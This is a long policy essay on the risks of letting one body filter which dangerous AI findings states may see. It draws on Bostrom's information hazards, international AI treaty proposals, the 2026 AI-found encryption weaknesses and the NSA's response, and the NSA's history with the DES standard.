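# Risks of a single filtering body deciding what AI findings states may see

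## What a filtering body is and why AI proposals include one

A filtering body is an organisation that sees findings in full and decides which ones others may see and in what form. The idea has entered AI policy because AI systems now produce results that some governments would rather not share with every other government, such as the weaknesses in encryption that AI models found in 2026. If several states oversee AI research together, someone has to decide what to tell each of them. Several published plans for international control of AI give that decision to one organisation, usually with little detail on how it would decide.

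Suppose thirty states pay for a joint AI laboratory, and its models find a way to get an engineered virus past the human immune system. Doctors could use the method to carry a corrected gene into patients whose bodies now reject such treatments. A weapons programme could use it to make a virus that vaccination does not stop. Only the laboratory's review office reads everything the models produce. In a four-page report, it tells the thirty governments that a treatment exists, that hospitals can order it ready to use, and that the office is withholding the manufacturing method.

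The review office is the filtering body. The raw findings are the models' complete output, before anyone removes or summarises anything. A government that receives only the four pages is an excluded state, even if it pays its full share of the budget and sits on the laboratory's board.

Capture means that the office comes to serve one state, company or faction instead of all those it reports to. If most of the senior staff come from the host country, and the host's defence ministry quietly gets a copy of the manufacturing method, the host has captured the office. Concealment means withholding a finding that the office's own rules require it to release. An office can do this without being captured. For example, its rules might require it to release the method once a countermeasure exists, but it keeps quiet when one arrives because publication would expose an earlier mistake in the laboratory.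 A captured office can also follow every rule, and so conceal nothing in this sense, if the host country wrote the rules. The excluded states get the same four pages in all these cases.

### The case for a single filter

A filter exists to contain information hazards, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined as risks that arise from spreading true information, or from the possibility of its spreading, where the information may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard can arise without such details, as when demonstrating that a nuclear bomb is possible makes it more likely that someone else will build one. An attention hazard arises when someone points to a dangerous possibility that is already public, which shortens an adversary's search through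 countless options.

By this scheme, the office's four-page report still discloses hazardous information. The office has removed the manufacturing steps, which are a data hazard, but has left in the idea hazard, which is the news that an engineered virus can get past the immune system. It has also left in the remark about holding something back. Bostrom warns that clumsy suppression often backfires, since an adversary who notices the attempt may infer that the secret is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. A careful office therefore has an honest reason to hide even the fact that it is withholding something, and a dishonest office would want to hide this too.

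Bostrom catalogued these harms but left open how common they are and how they compare with the benefits of information. His typology also doesn't settle whether the world needs one filter or many. The argument for one comes from a later paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016), which considers groups in which any member can take a step that affects everyone, whatever the others think. All the members want the common good, but each judges the step with some error. A harmful step will be taken if even one member overestimates its value by enough, and a larger group is more likely to include such a member.

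The mathematics is short. Let *V* be the true value of releasing a finding, negative if release does harm. Each body estimates *V* plus a random error, and *F* is the cumulative distribution of that error. A body wrongly judges the release to be good with probability *p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*). If *N* bodies judge independently and any one of them can release, the chance of a wrongful release is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

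If ten bodies each wrongly judge a dangerous finding safe 10% of the time, the chance that all ten get it right is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance of a wrongful release is about 65%. With five bodies it is 41%. If all thirty governments in the example held the method and could publish it, the chance would be 96%. In a case described by Bostrom and colleagues, the harm equals one standard deviation of the error, so each agent errs about 16% of the time and four agents bring the risk to about one half.

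The model is a strong argument for a filter among well-meaning states because it assumes none of them is reckless or selfish. However, its result depends heavily on the states making errors independently. Ten governments that rely on the same few virologists will tend to be right or wrong together, and the risk then falls back towards 10%. The 10% is an illustrative figure, not a measurement.

Bostrom and colleagues give a real example of this. Until the late 1970s, perhaps four governments knew the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb, and each had chosen to keep it secret. Staff at the magazine *The Progressive* believed that nuclear secrecy was feeding the Cold War, so they pieced the mechanism together and published it. Whether or not they were right, their decision alone was enough to end the secrecy that every one of those governments had chosen.

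Sharing and discussing what everyone knows fails for dangerous findings, according to the paper, because disclosure may be the step in dispute. Thirty governments cannot evaluate the manufacturing method together without all of them learning it. Each party could instead demand a higher expected benefit before it acts. In one version of the model, the right threshold rises from zero for a lone agent to 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four, in units of the standard deviation. Each agent would have to know how many others there are and trust them to make the same calculation.

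A third possibility is to hand the decision to one member. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately silly rule, that the tallest person decides and everyone else complies. Even this rule removes the curse, and its average results in the model come close to those of the sophisticated calculation. A standing review office with qualified staff ought to do better than the tallest person. (Majority voting does better still in their model.)

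There are also practical arguments for a single filtering body. An office that reads everything can notice when two findings, each harmless alone, combine into a weapon, while separate offices might each release their half. If thirty states each held a copy of the raw findings, there would be thirty places to steal them from. And without filtering, the country with the best models might keep its results to itself, which may leave small states with no report at all.

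### The cost: one decision is enough

With only one body deciding, the risk of error no longer multiplies across bodies, but that body still misjudges a dangerous finding 10% of the time. As Bostrom and colleagues say of a rule that lets the tallest member decide, nothing guards against the biases or mistakes of whoever decides.

The same arithmetic favors having many bodies when the risk is concealment. Suppose each body has a 10% chance of hiding a finding that it ought to release. With a single office, the chance that the finding stays hidden is one in ten. If ten independent bodies hold the finding and each can publish it, all ten must choose to hide it, and the chance of that is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. Assuming independence exaggerates the difference, as it did in the argument for the filter, because bodies under the same political pressure will hide the same things. Even so,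 ten bodies are less likely than one to conceal the finding. With one body, a single decision is enough, and the excluded states may never learn of it.

Spreading the decision among several states inside the office does not necessarily help, because giving each a veto biases the office towards withholding findings, even when every state is honest. The paper also covers groups in which any member can spoil an initiative, where the same formula applies with the sign reversed. Its examples are the Norse myth in which the god Baldr stays dead because one giantess refuses to weep for him, and the United Nations Security Council, whose five permanent members each hold a veto. If ten states can each veto the release of a safe and useful finding, and each independently misjudges it as dangerous 10% of the time, the finding is withheld 65% of the time.

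Concentrating findings in one office also makes that office worth attacking. Bostrom's typology includes a "knowing-too-much hazard", in which possessing information makes the holder a target. An office that alone holds a leading laboratory's raw findings would attract spies from excluded states and pressure from states that influence its budget.

Bostrom and colleagues concede that, judging by history, it is "not at all clear" that deferring to the group would have done good overall. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most people with clearance to read those documents presumably thought that leaking them was wrong, so a rule of deference would have kept Ellsberg quiet. An online reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, treats the passage as an admission that the historical record does not support the principle, which goes somewhat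 further than the passage does. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that the successes of lone actors may be easier to remember than their failures, and that people in the past may have deferred to authority too much for other reasons. But Ellsberg is still an awkward example for anyone designing a filter, because he exposed something that the authorised holders of a secret had kept from the public, and a well-secured filtering body would have very few people in a position to do the same.

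### The MIRI draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed of the AI proposals. It is a draft treaty, set out article by article with a commentary, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI wants governments to stop the race towards artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Under the treaty, an Executive Council, consisting at first of the United States and China, would set policy and the budget. Below it, a Coalition Technical Body under a Director-General would keep the registers of AI chips, coordinate inspections and test models.

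Under Article X, paragraph 4(b), the Technical Body gives the United States and China all the information it receives or generates, including declarations, monitoring data and inspection results, and "does not filter or withhold information" from them. Scher and colleagues expect both powers to insist on having their own analysts check compliance, and the clause is meant to supply those analysts with information.

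Some filtering still happens at an earlier stage. Under paragraph 3(f) of the same article, inspectors who visit a suspected site at short notice are to pass the Council only what is relevant to the agreement. Article IX likewise calls for reports on the monitoring of researchers to keep as much sensitive information confidential as possible. It is not obvious how the Technical Body could follow both that instruction and paragraph 4(b).

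The other members have no equivalent of paragraph 4(b), so for all but two members the Technical Body is a filtering body with wide discretion. Under Article XIII, it "may provide a summary" of its tests on AI models, and member states' officials may learn which tests it ran. The Director-General may share details with members or the public if they judge that this may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction from AI. Article III lets the Council invite selected members into its debates and give them relevant sensitive information. If a member formally questions another's compliance and asks the Council for help under Article XI, the Council provides "appropriate information", but it also decides what is appropriate.

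The draft also makes the two powers the most likely to capture it. The Council appoints and can recall the Director-General, whose four-year term is renewable once. Council members pay the regular budget, and each can veto the Technical Body's decisions. A Director-General who tried to warn the other members about something Washington or Beijing wanted kept quiet would risk a veto and recall.

A Research Controls division inside the Technical Body decides which research people may do. Article VIII restricts work that would be a material advance towards superintelligence or would undermine verification, such as better training methods for general-purpose AI, training methods that work outside monitored facilities, and more efficient AI chips. The division sorts restricted research into two classes, controlled and prohibited. Governments must monitor controlled research and make it available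 to the division for review. They must prevent prohibited research, and nobody may fund, teach or publish it. The division also interprets the boundary between the classes and can move it, subject to the Council's veto. In urgent cases, the Director-General can immediately change the boundaries of restricted research for thirty days.

Article IX requires each member to set up secure infrastructure for reporting and containing inadvertent discoveries that count as restricted research, and to share the reports with the division. Scher and colleagues compare the division's work to that of the American agency that decides which nuclear information is secret. Article VIII gives every member, including the smaller ones, a representative in the division, but the two articles do not specify whether those representatives would read the discovery reports or could describe them to their own governments.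 The commentary points to originator control as a way to protect secrets. Under this intelligence practice, whoever supplied a piece of information decides who else may receive it, and may be able to exclude even oversight bodies.

The joint laboratory's virus method would not enter this channel. Article VIII permits and encourages drug discovery and other specialised applications, and the method brings nobody closer to superintelligence. If the Technical Body came across the method while testing a model, the United States and China would receive it in full under paragraph 4(b), and the remaining members might receive a summary. Articles VIII and IX were written to contain dangerous progress in AI and provide no procedure for a dangerous finding that a permitted AI makes in biology or cryptography.

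### MAGIC and the Forethought project

An older proposal, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), would have put the research itself in a single secure facility with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of work. Signatory states would ban large training runs everywhere else and impose export controls on AI chips, chip designs and manufacturing equipment bound for states that did not join.

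MAGIC would limit what even its own member states could see. Hausenloy and colleagues worried that a technique for getting more out of small, safe models could make the largest existing models far more capable if it leaked. They therefore wanted research "thoroughly vetted" before anyone shared it with outside researchers, including those from signatory countries. They acknowledged that this would mean broad participation in the ban but narrow participation in the most advanced research. They argued that states without access to the internal research would still have reason to join, because they would gain economically and live in a safer world.

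Scientific results such as medical breakthroughs would go to all members equally, once somebody had verified that they posed no safety risks. Applied literally to the virus method, that test keeps the cure from everyone, because no cure that doubles as a weapon poses no risk. Any sensible office would look for a partial release, as the review office did with its ready-to-use treatment, and then the choice of what to leave out becomes the whole question. Hausenloy and colleagues do not say who would do the vetting, by what standard, or whether a member could appeal. Nor do they give a voting rule. Their scientists would work in separate compartments under non-disclosure agreements backed by prison terms, so an employee who noticed concealment would have few safe ways to report it. (The MIRI draft voids such agreements for people who report violations of the treaty, although a decision to withhold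 a summary that the Technical Body only *may* provide would not be a violation.)

Miotti, who had co-written the plan with two others, returned to it soon afterwards in *Taking control* (2023). He presents MAGIC as a form of "democratic oversight" in which development proceeds once world leaders and AI experts have determined that it would be safe and beneficial. His account of the consortium does not explain which leaders would decide, or what happens when they disagree.

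The most recent plan, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), is most specific about voting. Its model is Intelsat, the organisation that governments set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Votes would be based on investment. The United States would hold 52%, the other eight founders would share 15%, and countries in good standing would share 10%. Further countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%, though companies would get no vote. The plan's author expects many of the specifics to be wrong.

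A simple majority settles most questions, so the United States, with 52% of the votes, can settle them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes. The United States and all eight other founders together hold 67%, just enough, and nothing can pass against American opposition. The note's main text also requires two-thirds of the founding members to agree, which would mean at least five governments besides the American one, but the draft treaty in the appendix leaves this condition out. If companies bought the entire 23% and their shares dropped out of the count, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%. It could then take major decisions by itself, although one of the note's stated aims is that no single country should control superintelligence.

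Countries outside the project stay in good standing if they don't train frontier models without permission or attack members. In return they receive a share of the profits, cheap but restricted access to the project's models, trade in AI products, and a promise that nobody will use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries in bad standing lose all AI-related trade. The restriction on model access is itself a filter, because whoever sets it decides which questions scientists in non-member countries can get answered.

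Forethought gives no rule for dangerous findings. The project would own all the intellectual property and hire one or more private companies to do the development, so a contractor's staff would probably see a result like the virus method before any government did. The note does not say whether the contractor would have to report it, or to whom. The appendix lists the major decisions, including when to deploy a model and when to release its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but does not list telling member states about a discovery. The list may not be complete, but if disclosure counts as an ordinary decision, a simple majority decides it, and the United States could use its own votes to withhold the method from the other eight founders.

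## Encryption weaknesses found by AI in 2026

None of these international projects exists yet, but during 2026 the US government received a dangerous AI finding and had to decide how much of it to share. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, testing unreleased models, separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and reported them to the government. In December the rest of the world learned that the weaknesses exist, but not which encryption methods have them.

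The official advice that followed concerned public-key cryptography, which lets two computers agree on a secret key over an open line and lets a device check who signed a piece of software. Each method depends on a mathematical problem that is very hard to solve without the key. For RSA, the problem is splitting a huge number into its prime factors. Elliptic-curve cryptography depends on a different problem and uses shorter keys. A large enough quantum computer could solve both problems. Nobody has built one, but the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets American civilian standards, has already published replacements, called post-quantum standards. The main ones use lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

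### What the government and the companies released

On 30 November Anthropic published research in which one of its models found a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the company had first shown the results to outside cryptographers and the US government. Anthropic said the results had no practical consequences for today's systems but lowered its long-term confidence in some lattices. The papers were public, and outside cryptographers soon judged them interesting but no threat to cryptography in use.

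Two days later, on 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the United States and also helps protect its classified networks, told the owners, operators and vendors of those networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption immediately. It said AI companies had told the government about new findings that affect the security of some encryption already in use, but the announcement gave outsiders nothing to examine. The same day, the NSA issued a calmer statement with the White House's cyber office and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle endorsed the advice. Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptographer at Florida Atlantic University, said such a warning from the NSA was quite rare (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

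At first, readers could not be sure the agencies meant anything other than the lattice papers. Late on 3 December, NIST posted a short statement expressing confidence in its post-quantum standards and urging a faster transition. The privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian (2026) pointed out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that this confidence seemed to concern only the published lattice work, and that NIST named no affected algorithm either.

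OpenAI and Anthropic clarified part of this on 5 December, in a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026). They confirmed that each had found weaknesses, which were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect the post-quantum standards. They said the flaws lay in the underlying mathematics and had "always existed". Both companies said they would move their systems to post-quantum encryption by the first half of 2027, several years sooner than planned.

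The companies said they were withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also left out the names of the affected algorithms, without saying that they were doing so. Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the government had explained whether the findings weaken the mathematical assumptions behind the standards or break them completely.

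The companies said they had reported the weaknesses "promptly" and consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when", while stressing the need to move quickly. Outsiders cannot check any of this because the discovery dates have been withheld. Press accounts give only rough limits, with private talks beginning in the summer and Anthropic's cryptography work on hold from October. The government may have known of a problem for several weeks or several months before it warned the public.

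### Reading the two warnings

The NSA described the discoveries, together with the existing danger from quantum computers, as "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". In the joint statement, the NSA and its two partners said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography". Cornelißen (2026) calls the joint statement somewhat calmer in *NSA drängt zum Umstieg auf Post-Quanten-Krypto*, a German guide to the warnings.

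Both statements can be true. The NSA was addressing people who guard military and classified networks, and it included quantum computers in the threat. The joint statement rules out only a threat that is both immediate and widespread. Suppose an attack works today but takes fifty million dollars of computing to break each key. No criminal would spend that on a shopper's card number, but an intelligence service might spend it on the key that protects a foreign ministry's messages. Such an attack would be immediate but not widespread, and the companies' assurance that the findings "aren't an immediate threat to the public" could also be true.

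No published evidence suggests that anyone has such an attack. But either assurance was least comforting to foreign governments, which would be most at risk from an expensive, selective attack.

For example, a finance ministry whose tax system relies on elliptic curves might be in a country that received only the public statements. Its officials could reasonably conclude that the finding was real, because three agencies had vouched for it and eight companies, several of them fierce competitors, had backed the resulting advice. They could also conclude that some methods now in use were weaker than people had thought. Because the flaw was mathematical, they would know that no ordinary software patch could repair it and that the ministry would have to replace the affected method.

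The ministry's officials could not tell whether their own system was at risk, how much an attack would cost, whether it needed a quantum computer, or whether another country had found the same weakness. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to decrypt later. Migration protects what the ministry sends afterwards, but not messages that someone has already recorded, and the officials would not know which of their old secrets to treat as exposed or whether the NSA could now read those messages. Soghoian asks whether the agency knew of the weaknesses before the companies found them, and says that only people with access to classified information can answer.

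Outsiders tried to work out the missing names from the NSA's technical guidance, which listed several encryption methods for operators to find and remove from their systems. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, noticed that the list omitted RSA but included elliptic curves other than the two larger ones, P-384 and P-521. He inferred that curves with 256-bit keys were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought", probably through an attack that runs on ordinary computers. Adam Back, who heads the Bitcoin technology company Blockstream, called this "a reading comprehension mistake". Back said the list followed NSA rules from 2016, which had already excluded the smaller curves.

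Back's objection considerably weakens the inference. If the NSA would have published much the same list whether or not anyone had broken the smaller curves, the list reveals little about them. Cornelißen grants this but replies that it doesn't explain the breadth of industry support or why the NSA is now willing to accept hybrid encryption, which it had previously opposed. Hybrid encryption combines an old method with a post-quantum one. The NSA's change suggests hurry, but a properly built hybrid is meant to stay secure as long as either method holds, so accepting one doesn't reveal which older method has failed.

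Hints from people with better connections did not resolve the question. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, said the company had received a briefing and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. The security writer Bruce Schneier reported hearing from a reliable source that P-256, a very common curve, was broken, but warned that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advisories.

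This guessing caused problems of its own. Bitcoin, which depends on elliptic curves, fell sharply in value. The headline of Tangermann (2026), *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, went well beyond the agency's wording, while experts told Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption. Soghoian worried most that a rushed worldwide upgrade, without the years of planning and testing that preceded the year-2000 software repairs, could take down important systems. A ministry that doesn't know which method is weak has to treat every older method as suspect, instead of starting with the weak one.

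The secrecy may also have protected less than it seemed to. If Valsorda guessed correctly, any capable attacker could read the same guidance and learn where to look, which Bostrom called an attention hazard. If the guess was wrong, defenders may have started with the wrong systems.

### Who learned more

The NSA privately briefed at least one ally, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026), which cites the Financial Times. Ollie Whitehouse, the centre's chief technical officer, told the newspaper that the discovery was new and valid but posed no immediate threat. The centre also said the discovery concerned algorithms in current use, not those in Anthropic's lattice papers.

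A second government's confirmation helps states that received no briefing, but how much it helps depends on what Britain saw. British mathematicians may have had the method and tested it themselves, or the NSA may have shown them only its conclusions, in which case Whitehouse was repeating the NSA's assessment. Either way, a government that distrusts the NSA would not treat the British centre as an independent check, because Britain is one of America's closest intelligence partners.

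Cloudflare's briefing raises a different concern, because engineers at a private American company may have known more than the security agencies of many countries whose websites they protect. The company learned enough for its chief executive, Prince, to urge the public not to underestimate the problem, though he could not share the details.

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) responded on 3 December by advising companies, public authorities and other organisations to move to quantum-safe encryption quickly and consistently, according to *BSI empfiehlt zügigen Umstieg auf quantensichere Kryptografie* (2026). This advice was sensible even for an agency that had seen only the public statements, because the post-quantum replacements are the same whichever older method turns out to be weak. Cornelißen similarly tells software teams that the dispute over names hardly changes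 what they should do, only the order and pace, though order and pace make up most of the plan for a government with thousands of systems.

Officials elsewhere in Europe were less comfortable following Washington's lead. Politico reported in *The US encryption push unnerves Europe's cybersecurity apparatus* (2026) that they feared depending on American intelligence to judge which encryption is safe. They could not easily get a second opinion from independent experts. As Soghoian understood it, the people who knew the details had sworn secrecy, and those who spoke out risked losing access to the most significant event of their professional lives. Soghoian wants the US government to brief cryptographers and leave them free to talk, and wants NIST to speak for the government instead of the NSA.

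### The reported pause and the secret model reviews

On 3 December the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. A Reuters story, carried in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), added that Google had also paused, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Both said that Google's cryptography research had nearly stopped in November, and one said that Anthropic's had been on hold since October.

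The same two people described rules the NSA had proposed to the companies. Staff doing sensitive cryptography work would need American security clearances, and commercial users would find it harder to use the companies' models to look for weaknesses. The agency was also considering a right to the "first look" at any significant code-breaking result. Reuters could not establish whether these measures would become formal requirements or who would enforce them.

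A right to the first look would make the NSA a filtering body for whatever American AI companies discover about encryption. The United States could not capture the NSA in the sense used here, because the agency already serves the United States and owes other governments nothing. It might not be guilty of concealment either, since the reported proposals contain no rule that would require it to release anything. An excluded state could not accuse the agency of failing in its duties, even though that state needed a body with different duties.

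The NSA would also have a conflict of interest as the filtering body. A weakness in widely used encryption endangers American networks, but it may let the agency read traffic on foreign ones. The NSA has a long record of secret involvement in public encryption standards, which gives other governments reason to ask which interest it would put first.

One of Reuters' sources said that, under the proposals, some non-American cryptographers could lose access to their own work if the government classified it. American companies, which employ foreign specialists around the world, would have to seek exemptions or give the key research to Americans.

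The journalist Jim VandeHei described a broader kind of control in an Axios article, reposted by the forum user interstice (2026) as *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help unlock encryption. They had not cracked it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. VandeHei also reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back" several. He likened this to a secret regulatory regime but largely approved, calling it "smart, proactive thinking".

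VandeHei named no models, criteria or sources, so this claim is weaker evidence than the accounts of the pause, which several news organisations reported. If the claim is right, excluded states would find this kind of filtering especially hard to notice. The December statements at least revealed that someone was withholding something, but a foreign government may not know to ask about a model that a company never releases.

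On 8 December, after accounts that it had requested a pause, the NSA denied that it was slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The headline denial does not settle whether the NSA made the request, because an agency could truthfully deny slowing AI while asking three companies to stop one line of research. Two days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said on a podcast that the government was right to make decisions such as "who sees what when" in code-breaking research.

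### For and against restriction

The first argument for restriction is that repairs take a long time. A company can often fix a software bug with an update, but replacing a mathematical method means changing every device and program that relies on it. A US executive order of June 2026 gave federal agencies until 2030 to change how their most important systems exchange keys, until 2031 to change those systems' digital signatures, and until 2035 to finish the migration. Publishing a working attack before then would expose everyone who had not yet migrated.

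According to VandeHei, some intelligence officials also feared that China could steal the companies' work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption, and the companies are responsible for their own security. Stopping the research limits what there is to steal. Because two companies had found weaknesses separately, either could have published alone, as in the unilateralist's curse. Deciding together through the government removed that risk.

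The separate discoveries are also the best evidence against relying on secrecy. If two companies found weaknesses within the same few months, a third could do so too, and it might not be American. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who has won the Turing Award, favoured careful disclosure but argued against slowing legitimate research. Nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies, she argued, so slowing down would not stop adversaries from making them. Soghoian told Reuters that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that industry leaders and independent experts also argued that controls on research would harm national security.

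Much depends on how long the findings would stay secret. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models were only ninety days behind American ones, and said the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, which on those figures is about two-thirds of the lead. If the American findings date from October or earlier, a Chinese company that looked in the right place might reach them by about January 2027, before OpenAI and Anthropic expect to finish migrating their own systems and years before the federal deadlines. The general lead in AI may not match the lead in code-breaking. Secrecy would still delay criminals and weaker states, but it could not last through the whole migration.

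Goldwasser's argument applies more to the pause than to the decision to withhold the methods. A government can let research continue and still delay publication until defenders are ready. The companies noted in their joint statement that cryptographers come to trust a method because many people have tried and failed to break it. A halt to testing therefore leaves everyone less sure of the replacements as well. An excluded state loses more if the remaining research moves behind American security clearances, because it would then rely on post-quantum standards without knowing what the most capable models had found when they attacked them.

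### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, eight months before the encryption warnings, Anthropic set up a filter of its own. Citing a leap in hacking ability, it restricted its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations so that they could secure their software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. The research group Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

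Anthropic decided who could join the programme and use the model, and therefore who could choose which software to examine. A government outside the programme could still benefit if a member repaired a flaw in a common operating system and sent the update to every customer. For help with a tax or border-control system that only its own officials use, it would need access to the model or a member willing to examine the code.

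## The NSA's secret reviews of public encryption standards

The NSA secretly influenced public encryption standards decades before AI companies began bringing it their findings. In the 1970s it helped shape the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher for civilian data, and nobody explained the design to the public. In the 2000s it supplied a random number generator called Dual EC for another standard without showing how it had chosen two of the constants. Outside cryptographers suspected hidden weaknesses in the tables inside DES and in Dual EC. They were wrong about the tables but almost certainly right about Dual EC.

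### The tables inside DES

In 1973 NIST, then called the National Bureau of Standards, invited proposals for a cipher to protect unclassified government data. In *Under the Radar*, Landau (2014) explains that only IBM responded and that the NSA was the only government agency able to evaluate the design. NIST adopted a modified version of IBM's design in 1977.

DES scrambles a message 64 bits at a time, in sixteen rounds. Each round mixes bits of the secret key into the message and looks up the results in eight tables, called S-boxes, each of which turns six bits into four. The government published the tables but not the reasons for choosing the numbers in them. Critics worried that someone had chosen the numbers to give the NSA a shortcut for breaking the cipher.

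Around 1990 the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a new method of attack, differential cryptanalysis. The attacker takes two messages that differ in a few known places and follows the difference between them through the cipher. Suppose part of one message is 0110 and the same part of the other is 0101, so they differ in the last two places. DES mixes in the key by flipping each message bit that lines up with a 1 in the key. The key 1001 turns the two parts into 1111 and 1100, which still differ only in the last two places. Any other key would preserve the difference too, so the attacker doesn't need the key to know which difference enters a table.

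The tables change the difference, but some changes are more likely than others. *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) gives a case in which 8 of the 32 possible pairs of inputs produce the same output difference, when an even spread would give only two. The attacker picks a likely chain of differences through the rounds, gets the target to encrypt a huge number of message pairs, and looks for pairs with the predicted output difference. Each of those pairs helps narrow down the key.

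Biham and Shamir, in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, broke an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer. Even an improved attack on the full sixteen rounds was impractical, because it required the target machine to encrypt more than a hundred trillion messages chosen by the attacker. DES would have been much weaker if its substitution tables had been filled at random.

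Don Coppersmith, who helped design DES at IBM, disclosed in 1994 that the team had known about the attack by 1974 and had built the tables to resist it. One rule allowed no more than 8 of the 32 pairs to share an output difference. Other rules made a small difference spread into more tables, each of which cuts the attacker's chances to roughly a quarter or less. After discussions with the NSA, the team kept these rules secret because publishing them would have revealed the attack, which worked against many ciphers and gave the United States an advantage over other countries. Coppersmith was defending his own work, but anyone can check the tables against the rules.

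The secrecy therefore had an honest purpose, though it left other countries at a disadvantage. In the 1980s the Japanese telephone company NTT proposed a cipher called FEAL, and in 1988 a cryptographer broke a four-round version with some of the ideas that IBM and the NSA already knew. NTT's designers might have avoided the weakness if they had known those ideas too.

Accounts differ on how much the NSA contributed to the tables. In an assessment published with *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten credits the agency with improving them. Coppersmith presents them as IBM's work, with technical advice from the NSA. The NSA, in answers to a journalist published in Abernathy (1992), *The NSA Papers*, cited a 1978 Senate investigation that cleared it of any tampering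 with the design. If that is correct, the Senate cleared the agency about a year after NIST adopted DES, but critics could not test the finding for another twelve years.

### The short key

The short key was a real weakness. An earlier IBM design had a 64-bit key. The NSA wanted 48 bits, and according to a partly declassified agency history quoted by Landau, "they compromised on a 56-bit key". Each bit removed halves the number of keys an attacker has to try, so going from 64 to 56 made the search 256 times easier. Felten knows of no technical reason for the cut and notes that the shorter key did not make DES faster.

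In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in under three days. An intelligence agency could have afforded such a search much earlier. The NSA defended itself by citing the Senate's finding that DES was more than adequate for unclassified data for at least five to ten years, though people used it for longer.

The agency may thus have helped protect DES against a clever attack while making it easier to break for anyone with enough computers. Critics objected to the key length from the start because they could calculate its effect, but they had no similar way to judge the tables.

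### Voluntary review of research papers

By the late 1970s university researchers were producing new ciphers, and the NSA feared that their papers would expose weaknesses in American codes or prompt foreign governments to improve theirs. In 1977 an NSA employee, writing from a home address, warned a professional society that a planned symposium might break arms export law. The agency's director, Bobby Inman, later denied any attempt to suppress research. The symposium went ahead, but professors presented some of their graduate students' papers so that their universities would provide legal backing.

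The American Council on Education set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980 at Inman's request. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, writes that the group's nine members, who had neither sought nor received security clearances, rejected compulsory review partly because they could not judge how much secrecy was necessary.

The group proposed a voluntary trial instead. Authors would send a manuscript to the NSA when they submitted it to a journal. The agency would return it promptly with any changes, deletions or delays it wanted, and explain them "to the extent feasible". An author who disagreed could ask for a review by five people, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. The author remained free to publish regardless of the reviewers' decision.

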